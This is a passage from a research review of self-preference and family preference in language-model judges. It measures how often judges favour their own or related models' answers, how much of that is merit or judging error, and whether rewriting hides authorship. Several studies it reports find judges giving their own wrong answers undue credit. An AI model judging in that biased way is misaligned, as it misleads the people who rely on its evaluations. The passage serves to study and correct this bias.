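
Readers relied on a related model's passage almost as much as on their own, as we would expect if familiarity or agreement mattered more than authorship. But there are only 24 ways to match four readers with four authors, so the *p*-value of 0.042 for the own-model premium is the lowest this test could give. The family effect could be due to chance (*p* = 0.17).

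Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage restates what the model already believes, so in this table a preference for its own text is indistinguishable from a preference for text it agrees with. Żatuchin found no clear preference for the judge's own model when the competing texts described the same item from the same facts.

Tan and colleagues tried to remove the effect of belief by asking each reader the questions without any passages and keeping only those on which its answer from memory matched neither passage. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B reading their own and each other's passages, the own-text premium was 0.13 on all the questions and 0.115 on this smaller set. So agreement with the remembered answer explains little of the premium for these two readers. That weakens the case for shared belief here but doesn't rule it out, because one short answer captures little of what a model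 believes, and a passage can make other claims that its author finds plausible. The models were also answering questions rather than judging which of two texts was better.

### Why judges favor related models

Related models often share training data and habits of style, so this view predicts that a judge will favor models from its own family even when it doesn't mistake their writing for its own. It also predicts a weaker preference for relatives that write or think differently from the judge.

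The clearest measurements come from a comparison of four model families by Awuni and colleagues, who collected 9,312 verdicts on answers to 194 prompts. Having a judge from the same family gave a lift of 8.4 percentage points for Gemma 2, 7.6 for both Yi 1.5 and Qwen 2.5, and 3.4 for Llama 3.1.

Yi's result shows why the researchers had to compare different judges on the same answers. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers, the weakest of the four, an average support of 0.497, while the other judges gave them only 0.421. Without that comparison, Yi's judge would look unbiased, because its average was slightly less than half. The corresponding averages for Qwen were 0.620 and 0.544, so the difference was 0.076 for both models.

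Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the relatives' answers were better in a way the other judges had missed. Two researchers compared answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266 pairs. Of these, 248 could be matched with verdicts from all four judges. Accounting for the human verdicts on those pairs barely changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds.

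The judges could predict answers from their own model family much more easily than other answers. Over the first 400 characters of each answer, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the others, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Once the researchers accounted for this difference, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The odds advantage for answers from the judge's family therefore fell from about 35% to about 12%.

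Awuni and colleagues describe the 61% as a statistical reduction and make no causal claim, and predictability partly reflects agreement about content, so the figure is not an estimate of how much family preference a rewrite could remove. The result still fits a mixed explanation well, in which familiarity is closely tied to much of the preference and something else accounts for the rest.

Family preference also appears in medical evaluation. Żatuchin reports that Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, had nine judges evaluate clinical answers from five models and used physicians as the reference. Judges favored sibling models by 6.6 points within the GPT family and by 11.5 points within the Gemma family.

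The size of the effect depends on the task as well as the model family. In the programming tests by Pombal and colleagues, eleven of twelve judges were more lenient toward failures by related models than toward failures by unrelated ones. Both Llama judges were about 1.2 times as likely to excuse a related model's failure as an unrelated model's on these tests, but they were less likely to do so on medical conversations, with ratios of 0.78 and 0.72. A general preference for the family's style would not produce that reversal by itself. Both Claude judges also had ratios below 1 on the medical task.

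Models from different developers can also be related, if one was trained on the other's output. According to Pombal and colleagues' summary of *Preference Leakage*, judges can favor models trained on synthetic data that the judges generated. Such a model shares with the judge whatever it learned from that data, which could include phrasing and claims.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also report that a judge's self-preference is influenced by the data used in its post-training, the later stage in which a model learns how to respond to users. A judge from a different company may therefore still be familiar with a debater's style or share its beliefs.

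### What the view predicts about rewriting

On this view, the bonus *b* in the earlier model of judging has two parts, *b* = *w* + *s*, where *w* comes from familiar wording and *s* from shared belief. Uniform rewriting should make *w* roughly equal for both texts, so it cancels, but leave *s* unchanged.

Take two equally good answers, and let the judge's own have a bonus of 0.4, of which 0.25 comes from wording and 0.15 from belief. Before rewriting, the judge prefers its own answer about 60% of the time. After a perfect uniform rewrite only the 0.15 remains, and the figure falls to about 54%. (These numbers are invented, and the real split is what the experiments have to find out.)

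How much preference survives rewriting should depend on the task. Two summaries of one news article mostly repeat the same facts, so a uniform rewrite should remove most of the preference. When two answers blame different causes for a shipwreck, the rewrite has to keep the disagreement, so a judge that already agrees with one answer should still prefer it, even if the judge wrote neither.

Lighter methods of hiding the author can also help distinguish this view from the recognition view. Replacing two words of a long answer with synonyms barely changes its average perplexity, so it should barely change a preference based on familiarity. But it could greatly change a preference based on recognition, if recognition depends on a few fragile cues. Having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer should reduce the preference under either view, because it makes that answer both more familiar to the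 judge and harder to tell from the judge's own.

Researchers can also measure the judge's perplexity on both texts after a rewrite. If the gap in perplexity has closed and the judge still favors its own answer, familiar wording can't be the reason. A remaining gap is harder to interpret, because the rewrite may have kept some of the original phrasing, or the judge may find one conclusion more probable.

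## The view that most of the measured preference is merit or judging error

Recognition and familiarity could each explain a judge's bias toward its own answers, but it is not obvious how large that bias is. A judge may pick its own answer because the answer is right, or because it can't solve the problem and would have accepted another model's wrong answer just as easily. In both cases, who wrote the answer doesn't affect the choice.

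### When the judge's own answer is right

Chen, Wei and colleagues argue for the merit explanation. They had eleven open-weight judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice factual questions) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks), so the researchers could check which answers were correct with an answer key or a test program.

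The models that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each benchmark, but they were better judges too. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the correlation between solving problems and judging them was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for MMLU and 0.90 for code. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to one of these mathematics questions, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MMLU and code, the figures for both models were between 81% and 89%.

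A high share of deserved wins can come entirely from the judge being good at mathematics, so these percentages don't rule out bias. Suppose a judge and its rival disagree on 100 questions, and the judge's answer is correct on 95 of them. If the judge always picked its own answer without reading either one, it would still be right 95% of the time. Any bias would show up only in the other five questions.

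When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Weaker models tended to do this less. A strong judge's self-preference may barely distort a benchmark total because the judge is rarely wrong, but merit doesn't explain why it so seldom chooses the rival's answer when its own is wrong.

### Subtracting quality without an answer key

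Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore used a panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) to estimate how good each answer was, and defined the *DBG score* as

DBG score = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the panel gives those answers).

A positive score means that the judge favors its own answers more than the panel thinks they deserve.

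In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both answered 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and each then judged both sets of answers. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% and Llama gave them 50.0%, so Qwen appears to favor itself slightly when Llama's judgment is the baseline. When the panel's judgment is the baseline, Llama appears to favor itself instead. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 points. The panel gave Llama's answers 45.5%, while Llama gave them 50.0%, so Llama's score is +4.5. With 500 questions, a difference of two points could easily be chance.

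A judge can score near zero without treating its own answers fairly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of measure equals the credit a judge wrongly gives itself minus the credit it wrongly denies itself. Qwen would get the same −2.2 if it wrongly chose its own answer in 10% of all the comparisons and wrongly chose the other answer in 12.2%.

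The score also shrinks when one model is much better than the other. In the earlier model of judging, a bonus of 0.4 raises the win rate from 50% to 60% between equally good answers. If the judge's answers have a quality advantage of 3, the same bonus raises it only from 95.3% to 96.8%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave itself 93.0%, and the panel gave it 92.4%. A bonus large enough to explain that 0.6-point gap would produce a gap of about two points between equally good answers.

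The panel is only an approximation. Its verdict matched that of human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%). Models may also share preferences that people don't have. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges against human preferences in seven languages and found that the five best agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If a panel shares a judge's preferences, the DBG score will miss that part of the bias.

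Small models had the largest DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct only 2.1. A tiny model can score as high as 41.7 without favoring its own text. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer about 50% of the time, and if its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score will be about 42 points.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

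Roytburg and colleagues designed the *evaluator quality baseline* to separate this kind of guessing from self-preference. In the ferry case, model A wrongly blames the captain and model B rightly blames the cargo door. Suppose A, as the judge, gives its own answer a 60% chance of being better. The researchers then find another model that got the question wrong, say model C, which blames the engine. They show A the answers from C and B, and A gives C's answer a 55% chance. Only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference, because A favors a wrong answer almost as strongly when another model wrote it.

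For a question *x*, the difference is

Δ*s*(*x*) = *s*(*x*, own answer, rival's answer) − *s*(*x*, other model's answer, rival's answer),

where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers listed, averaged over both orders of presentation. If several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average the judge's votes for their answers. They then average Δ*s* over all the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than the rival's, and test whether the result is greater than zero.

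Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Some of the results are below, with the third column calculated from the other two figures:

| Judge and dataset | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for other models' worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
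| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model with the DBG score of 41.7, votes as if at random, picking the worse answer half the time whichever model wrote it.

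Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, and find that half of the experiments no longer show a statistically significant effect once this is accounted for. This is strong evidence that earlier measurements were inflated. But the 89.6% is a share of the full rate at which a judge votes for its own worse answer, including the 50% that a coin toss would produce, so it doesn't measure how much of the judge's excess preference disappears.

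The figure also matches the simple average of the percentage reductions in the main results table, excluding the four for news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100%. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B's preference fell from 18.7 to −12.6 points, which counts as a 167% reduction and offsets smaller reductions by judges that kept much of their preference. On MATH500, the average reduction was almost 99%, although Qwen2.5-72B kept 20 of its 54 points.

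The results on the news summaries used by Panickssery and colleagues weaken the early evidence the most. Roytburg and colleagues had GPT-5 decide which summary in each pair was better, then looked at the pairs in which the judge, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, had written the worse one. Both judges voted for their own worse summaries about half the time, but for other models' worse summaries 67% to 70% of the time. By this measure, neither judge had any self-preference.

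GPT-4 may have preferred the replacement summaries because they were better, so the result doesn't show that it dislikes its own. The replacements came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and although they had lost to the same rival, they may have lost more narrowly. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement can be much better or worse than the original, especially on subjective tasks. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning experiments, in which preference rose along with recognition.

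### The judges that keep a clear preference

Seven of the eleven judges had a difference at or below zero on MATH500, but only two did on MMLU. On MMLU, the difference grew with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3B model through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 for the 72B model. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest difference, at 23.3. So the tendency that Chen, Wei and colleagues found in strong judges remains after the control, but is weaker.

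The measured preference also depends on which model the judge is compared with. When GPT-3.5 had the right answer to a mathematics problem and Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong one, Qwen voted for its own answer 96.5% of the time, 38.8 points more than for other models' wrong answers. Against Mistral-7B, it voted for its own wrong answers even more often (99.6%), but the difference was only 4.9 points, because it also usually preferred other models' wrong answers to Mistral's correct ones. These figures come from few questions, since Qwen2.5-72B seldom got the mathematics wrong, and the main table lists only 20 incorrect examples for it.

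Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test using only replacement answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. In the ferry case, model C would also blame the captain. If A favors its own answer because it believes the captain was to blame, it should favor C's answer just as much. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own answer by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. None of the other eight judges favored its own.

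Belief in the conclusion can't fully explain those three judges' preference, so something else in the answer, such as its wording or its chain of reasoning, must contribute. Rewriting has the best chance of removing this part of the preference, though a faithful rewrite would keep the reasoning.

The researchers offer one more piece of evidence for judging error, though it is weaker than the subtraction of votes. On questions a judge had answered wrongly, its uncertainty was similar whether or not its own answer was in the pair, with a correlation of 0.85 across experiments. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when the vote is split evenly. But a 70% vote for the judge's own answer has the same entropy as a 70% vote against it, so similar entropy doesn't show that the judge treated both authors alike.

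### Experiments with averages near zero

If most self-preference comes from merit or judging error, it should disappear when researchers hold the facts fixed or check the answers by machine. Two experiments roughly fit this prediction.

The first is Żatuchin's reanalysis of *AI–AI Bias* (2025) by Laurito, Davis and colleagues. In the original experiment, five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, then chose between each description and one written by a person. Żatuchin compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose text from the other models, after adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge liked model-written text in general.

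For products, the models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 points for their own. Over all 21,828 valid choices, the premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin estimates that the combined data would have revealed a true premium of five points 97% of the time. The models did strongly prefer model-written text in general. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

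Position bias could have greatly distorted the result for one judge. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to disfavor its own product descriptions by 19.5 points compared with other models' descriptions, but it favored its own by 1.9 points on the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. It had decided 72% of the pairs containing its own text by position, against 26% of the others.

The reanalysis covers no models released after 2024, and the judges never had to choose between their own text and another model's. The result for films is also less certain, with a premium of 5.4 points and an interval from −1.3 to 12.1. Żatuchin declares a business interest in whether models share one taste, because he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

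*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. The study used drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capital letters, and a program confirmed that each proposed edit fixed the problem. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model did so in a new one. Over 85 drafts, the models that had written them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points, with an interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models were defensive about their own drafts.

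But the other models varied in strictness, with rejection rates from 8.8% to 43.6% depending on whose drafts they were reviewing. Comparison with a strict reviewer could hide a model's resistance to corrections of its own draft. Guey and Bougault therefore do not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. They used four mid-tier models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes of this kind. Accepting an edit to capital letters is also very different from judging which of two arguments is better.

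### What an average can hide

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges differ in how much they favor their own answers, so a small average can hide a strong preference in some of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from twenty other models to 100 AlpacaEval requests, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The paper measured self-preference as the rate at which each of the twenty models, acting as a judge, picked its own answer over an equally good one in both orders of presentation, minus the rate at which it picked an arbitrary answer in both orders when neither was its own.

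LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to zero. The average bias over all twenty is about +1.7 points, roughly the same as the premium in Żatuchin's reanalysis, but almost none of the judges had a bias near that average. Even two versions of one model differed, with a bias of +22.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and +2.4 for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

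Yang and colleagues may be measuring something broader than self-preference. If a judge likes long answers and writes longer ones than its rivals, it will pick its own more often than an arbitrary answer, regardless of who it thinks wrote them. Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove this effect. The two scoring models also agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably not equal. These problems could easily change the size of one judge's bias, but they are less likely to produce a spread of more than 50 points.

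In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues calculated how much more often a judge favored a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. If a judge favored those answers 10 points more than people did and the unrelated judges favored them 4 points more, the result would be 6 points. The subtraction removes errors that the judges share, so a positive result is hard to attribute to general judging error.

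In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favored the related model's answers, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for answers from an early version of GPT-4. The effect was greater for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3) than for safety (1.7). Most of this is family preference, because the judge evaluated its own model's answers in only two pairings. In those two, GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points and Llama-3.3-70B disfavored its own by 3.2.

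The human verdicts are not very secure, since a single annotator labeled each pair before a second person reviewed it. Two of the six unrelated judges also often failed to give a usable verdict. Still, Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavored its own answers here but had the largest self-preference of any judge on MMLU in the study by Roytburg and colleagues, so a single judge's level of bias may not be fixed. Anyone planning to use a model as a judge needs to test it on the kind of question it will be judging, preferably with answers from the same rival models.

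### How much is left for rewriting to remove

If merit explains a judge's preference for its own answers, a successful rewrite should reduce how often the judge picks them only to the rate they deserve. For DeepSeek-V3 in Mahbub and Feng's data, that rate would be the 66% it earned by the answer key. A rewrite that pushed the figure to 50% would have damaged the judge's ability to recognize better answers.

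The remedy for judging error is a better judge or a better way of using one. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. The benefit was inconsistent once the evaluator quality baseline was applied. Reasoning reduced Llama-3.3-70B's difference on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but Qwen2.5-14B's difference on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% among the judges that had shown a marked bias, without any rewriting of the answers.

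The baseline also suggests a better way to test rewriting, which is to rewrite other models' wrong answers to the same questions as well as the judge's own. If researchers rewrite only the judge's own wrong answers and it then votes for them less often, they can't tell whether the rewrite hid the author or made the mistakes easier to see. If votes for both sets of answers fall equally, the rewrite has made the judge better at spotting everyone's mistakes. Only a larger fall for its own answers would show that the rewrite had reduced self-preference.

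## Which traces of the author survive a rewrite

The three explanations predict different effects from hiding the author, but an ordinary rewrite may not hide the author. Programs trained to identify which model wrote a text still do much better than chance after another model paraphrases it. How much accuracy they lose depends on which authorship cues the rewrite changes, and some cues are much harder to change than others.

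### One argument before and after a rewrite

Suppose model A defends its answer about the ferry like this:

> Certainly! The captain **ignored a storm warning** — and the timeline proves it: (1) the coast guard issued the warning at 14:10; (2) the ferry left port at 14:30; (3) a second ferry stayed in the harbor. Ultimately, this was a failure of judgment, not of equipment.

Another model rewrites it in a plain style:

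> The ferry sank because its captain ignored a storm warning, not because of faulty equipment. The coast guard sent the warning at 14:10, and the ferry left twenty minutes later. Another ferry stayed in the harbor.

Words and punctuation are the shallowest cues, and the rewrite removed most of them, including "Certainly", "Ultimately", the dash and the semicolons. Formatting and length are slightly deeper. The rewrite removed the bold type and the numbered list, but shortened the text only from 43 words to 40.

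The rewrite keeps the original order of points. Both versions start with the conclusion, give the facts in the same sequence and end by contrasting judgment with equipment. A freer rewrite could start with the facts and drop the contrast, but this might weaken the argument.

The choice of evidence is an even deeper trace. Model A relied on the timeline and on what another ferry did, while a different model might have quoted a crew member or described the captain's record. A rewriter can't replace this evidence without writing a different argument. The deepest trace is the answer itself, which any faithful rewrite has to keep. If model A tends to blame people and model B tends to blame equipment, the conclusion alone is a clue to the author, provided that each model chose which conclusion to argue for.

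### How classifiers do on rewritten text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model to identify which of the five models wrote an answer, and tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

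The researchers then had another model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers, and trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell only to 91.4% after paraphrasing and to 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Summarizing each answer in one paragraph lowered accuracy much further, to 58.1%, which is still almost three times chance.

Sun and colleagues infer that meaning identifies a model better than exact wording does. Their paraphrases are weak evidence for this, because the rewriter had to keep the meaning but could also leave the layout, length and order of points unchanged. Shallow cues can also be enough to identify a model. A classifier reached 73.1% accuracy when the researchers replaced every word with "xxx" and left only headings, lists and other formatting. Another reached 88.9% on shuffled words without punctuation.

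Asking models to write plainly hid their identity about as little as paraphrasing did. Sun and colleagues told four small open-weight models to avoid lists, bold type and other formatting. A classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote an answer fell from 96.3% to 91.4%, where chance was 25%. Paraphrasing the same models' original answers had lowered it to 92.2%. A debate organizer who only asks the debaters for plain text should therefore expect most traces of the author to remain.

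Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated the kinds of cue more carefully. They used one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, and collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each answer. A program then stripped out the formatting, punctuation and capital letters, and cut 15 words from each end of any answer longer than 50 words. Chance was 12.5%, and the classifiers had these accuracies:

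| Cues available to the classifier | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Vocabulary statistics and grammar | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and short sequences of letters | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding (numbers meant to represent meaning) | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All of these | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

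With all the cues available, paraphrasing lowered the classifier's score by 9.5 points. Stripping without paraphrasing lowered it by 14.4 points, and doing both lowered it by 25.5, slightly more than the sum. The two steps therefore seem to remove mostly different cues, and a rewrite that changes every sentence but keeps the layout leaves some of them in place. GPT-4o mini had instructions to keep each answer's tone, approximate length and division into paragraphs and lists, which explains why the first row barely changes after paraphrasing.

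Words remained the most informative single kind of cue even after both steps, but GPT-4o mini may still have changed the original style. In the ferry argument, "coast guard", "harbor" and "14:10" appear in both versions because they belong to the evidence. A classifier that counts words will pick up a model's choice of evidence along with its favorite phrases. Modarres and colleagues note that the embedding, conversely, also captures some style, so no row of the table isolates a single depth of cue.

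Neither study tested uniform rewriting exactly. Sun and colleagues asked for a paraphrase, and Modarres and colleagues told the rewriter to preserve tone and formality. A uniform rewrite would impose the same tone on every text, and could also impose the same length and layout. The remaining accuracy should then be lower than 71.9%, and perhaps lower than 55.9%, but we can't determine the exact figure from these experiments.

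### Which texts are easiest to trace

A rewrite hides the difference between two related models better than the difference between two families. Modarres and colleagues' classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B with about 62% accuracy before any rewriting and 54.7% after paraphrasing and stripping, where chance would give 50%. For Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, accuracy fell from about 71% to 59.9%. A judge that could no longer tell its own text from a related model's might therefore still have enough information to favor its family.

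Traces of a model's family can also persist when its developer releases a new model. Ko, Lee and colleagues (*Who's Behind the Text?*, 2026) trained a classifier on older versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. It identified the right family for 99.7% of texts from those versions and 84.3% of texts from versions not used in training. Accuracy was 74.3% when the kind of writing was also new. These texts were not paraphrased, so the figures don't show whether the traces survive a rewrite.

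How accurately a classifier can identify the model also depends heavily on the type of text. In one test, Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, without rewriting the answers. It identified the right model for 95.3% of the texts that argued a case or gave advice, but for only 39.4% of those that combined supplied notes and 35.9% of those that restated a supplied passage. When a task fixes the content, less of the text depends on which model writes it. Debates about a passage are only partly constrained in this way, because the debaters have to take their evidence from the same passage but can argue freely.

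Modarres and colleagues suggest that longer texts are easier to trace because the cues accumulate. In one test, after paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy was about 22% with 50 words from the start or middle of an answer, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 50% with the whole answer. In Carro and colleagues' debates, a judge reading all the turns would have up to 300 words from which to identify each author.

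*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) presents a classifier for models that write as advocates in political analysis, the case closest to debate. According to the paper, earlier work had considered removing names from the prompts sufficient only as long as no such classifier existed.

### Signatures without style

A classifier can identify an author from the choice of content even when it has no access to style. *StoryScope* (2026) compares 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each, written by humans and five models (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Kimi) from the same 10,272 prompts. Its classifier used 304 storytelling features, such as how much control the characters have over events and whether the story departs from chronological order.

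With these features alone, it reached an F1 score of 68.4% in assigning stories to the six sources, more than 97% of its score when it could also use stylistic cues. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed and false attributions, and guessing would give about 17%. Some of this comes from the human stories, which were easy to tell from the rest. A 5,000-word story also has room for many more choices than a short argument. Still, the result suggests that order and selection can reveal nearly as much about the author as all the cues together, at least in fiction.

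In the label experiment by Chae and colleagues, the models put together sets of story ideas by picking sentences from a list of 200. They wrote nothing themselves, so the sets carried no trace of their style. Each of the ten models made 30 selections. A simple classifier compared each selection with the five most similar ones and correctly identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, where chance was 10%. The models thus had recognizable habits of selection, much as one debater might regularly cite timelines and another witnesses.

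The same models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Some judges scored their own selections much higher than the others. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave its own an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79. Merit could explain much of that difference, because nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections lower, giving them 3.75 and the others 4.65.

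To separate self-preference from merit, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model,

score = β₀ + β·(own selection) + judge + selector + selection,

where "own selection" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms adjust for how strict each judge is, how good each model's selections are in general, and how good the particular selection is. The coefficient β is the self-preference that remains.

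Across all ten judges, β was 0.18 points and statistically significant. However, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 gave almost all selections one of two neighboring scores. Without these two judges, β was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Because excluding judges after seeing their scores can bias the result, the researchers also ran an analysis that kept all ten and allowed β to differ between judges. The average β was again not significant. But β varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion, so some may well have favored or penalized their own selections.

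A classifier could identify the author from the selections, but the judges on average did not favor their own. Chae and colleagues suggest that the signature may have been too weak for the judges to recognize. They didn't ask the judges which selections were theirs, so some judges may instead have recognized their own but given this no weight. The judges saw only one selection at a time, which would have made recognition harder.

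The result also counts against the familiarity explanation, but only in part. Chae and colleagues argue that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, but every model picked from the same sentences, so those selections had no advantage in wording. The experiment suggests that a familiar choice of content is not enough to produce a preference on average, but it didn't test the effect of familiar wording. If wording is the main cause, a uniform rewrite could remove most of the preference and still leave enough of the author's choices for a classifier to detect.

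### From a classifier's accuracy to a judge's bias

A classifier can learn from thousands of labeled examples that an ordinary judge lacks, but those examples have to match the text it classifies. In an early experiment, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, trained a classifier only on original texts from six models and human authors, then tested it on texts that ChatGPT had paraphrased up to three times. The F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after the first paraphrase, then to 0.31 after the second and 0.29 after the third. The classifier attributed most of the paraphrases to ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on paraphrases, lost only a few points. The two studies also used different texts and methods, but an untrained judge is probably more like the classifier that had never seen a paraphrase.

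Even in text that hasn't been rewritten, a judge can miss traces that a simpler program finds. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o and a program that measures style could tell whether a person or a model had continued a passage, which is easier than telling one model from another. On GPT-4o's own continuations, the program was right 82% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. GPT-4o did better on Llama's continuations, where it was right 85% of the time, slightly more often than the program.

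A trace can also be obvious without affecting the verdict. A judge might notice that an argument begins with "Certainly" and give this no weight at all. What a classifier's accuracy does provide is a limit on the possible bias. Take two models that are equally likely to have written an unlabeled text, and let *a* be the accuracy of the best possible classifier. If a judge approves each text with some probability, its average approval rate for one model's texts can exceed its rate for the other's by at most

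2*a* − 1.

If *a* is 50%, the texts contain no information about the author and the two rates must be equal. If *a* is 54.7%, as for the two Llama 3.1 models after paraphrasing and stripping, the rates can differ by at most 9.4 points, including any difference due to the texts' merit. This limit holds only if no classifier can exceed 54.7%, and testing a real classifier shows only that *a* is at least as high as that classifier's accuracy. If *a* is 99%, the rates can differ by up to 98 points, but the judge's actual bias could still be zero.

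## What rewriting did to the preference in experiments

Experiments on rewriting seem to conflict. Mahbub and Feng had judges restate the rival's answer in their own words, and the judges then favored their own answers more than before. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model restate both answers in one style, and the preference shrank. Differences in who did the rewriting, which texts they rewrote and how sharply the answers disagreed can explain most of the conflict.

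### Changing two words in the judge's own answer

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of around 4,200 words. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered 2,086 questions by picking one of four options and giving a short reason. The models then judged one another's answers in pairs. Mahbub and Feng discarded inconsistent verdicts and kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, so the two answers in every remaining pair disagree.

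In the harmful cases, the judge's own answer is wrong, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the rival's answer. The three larger judges were much less accurate on these cases than on pairs in general. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall but less accurate on the harmful cases.

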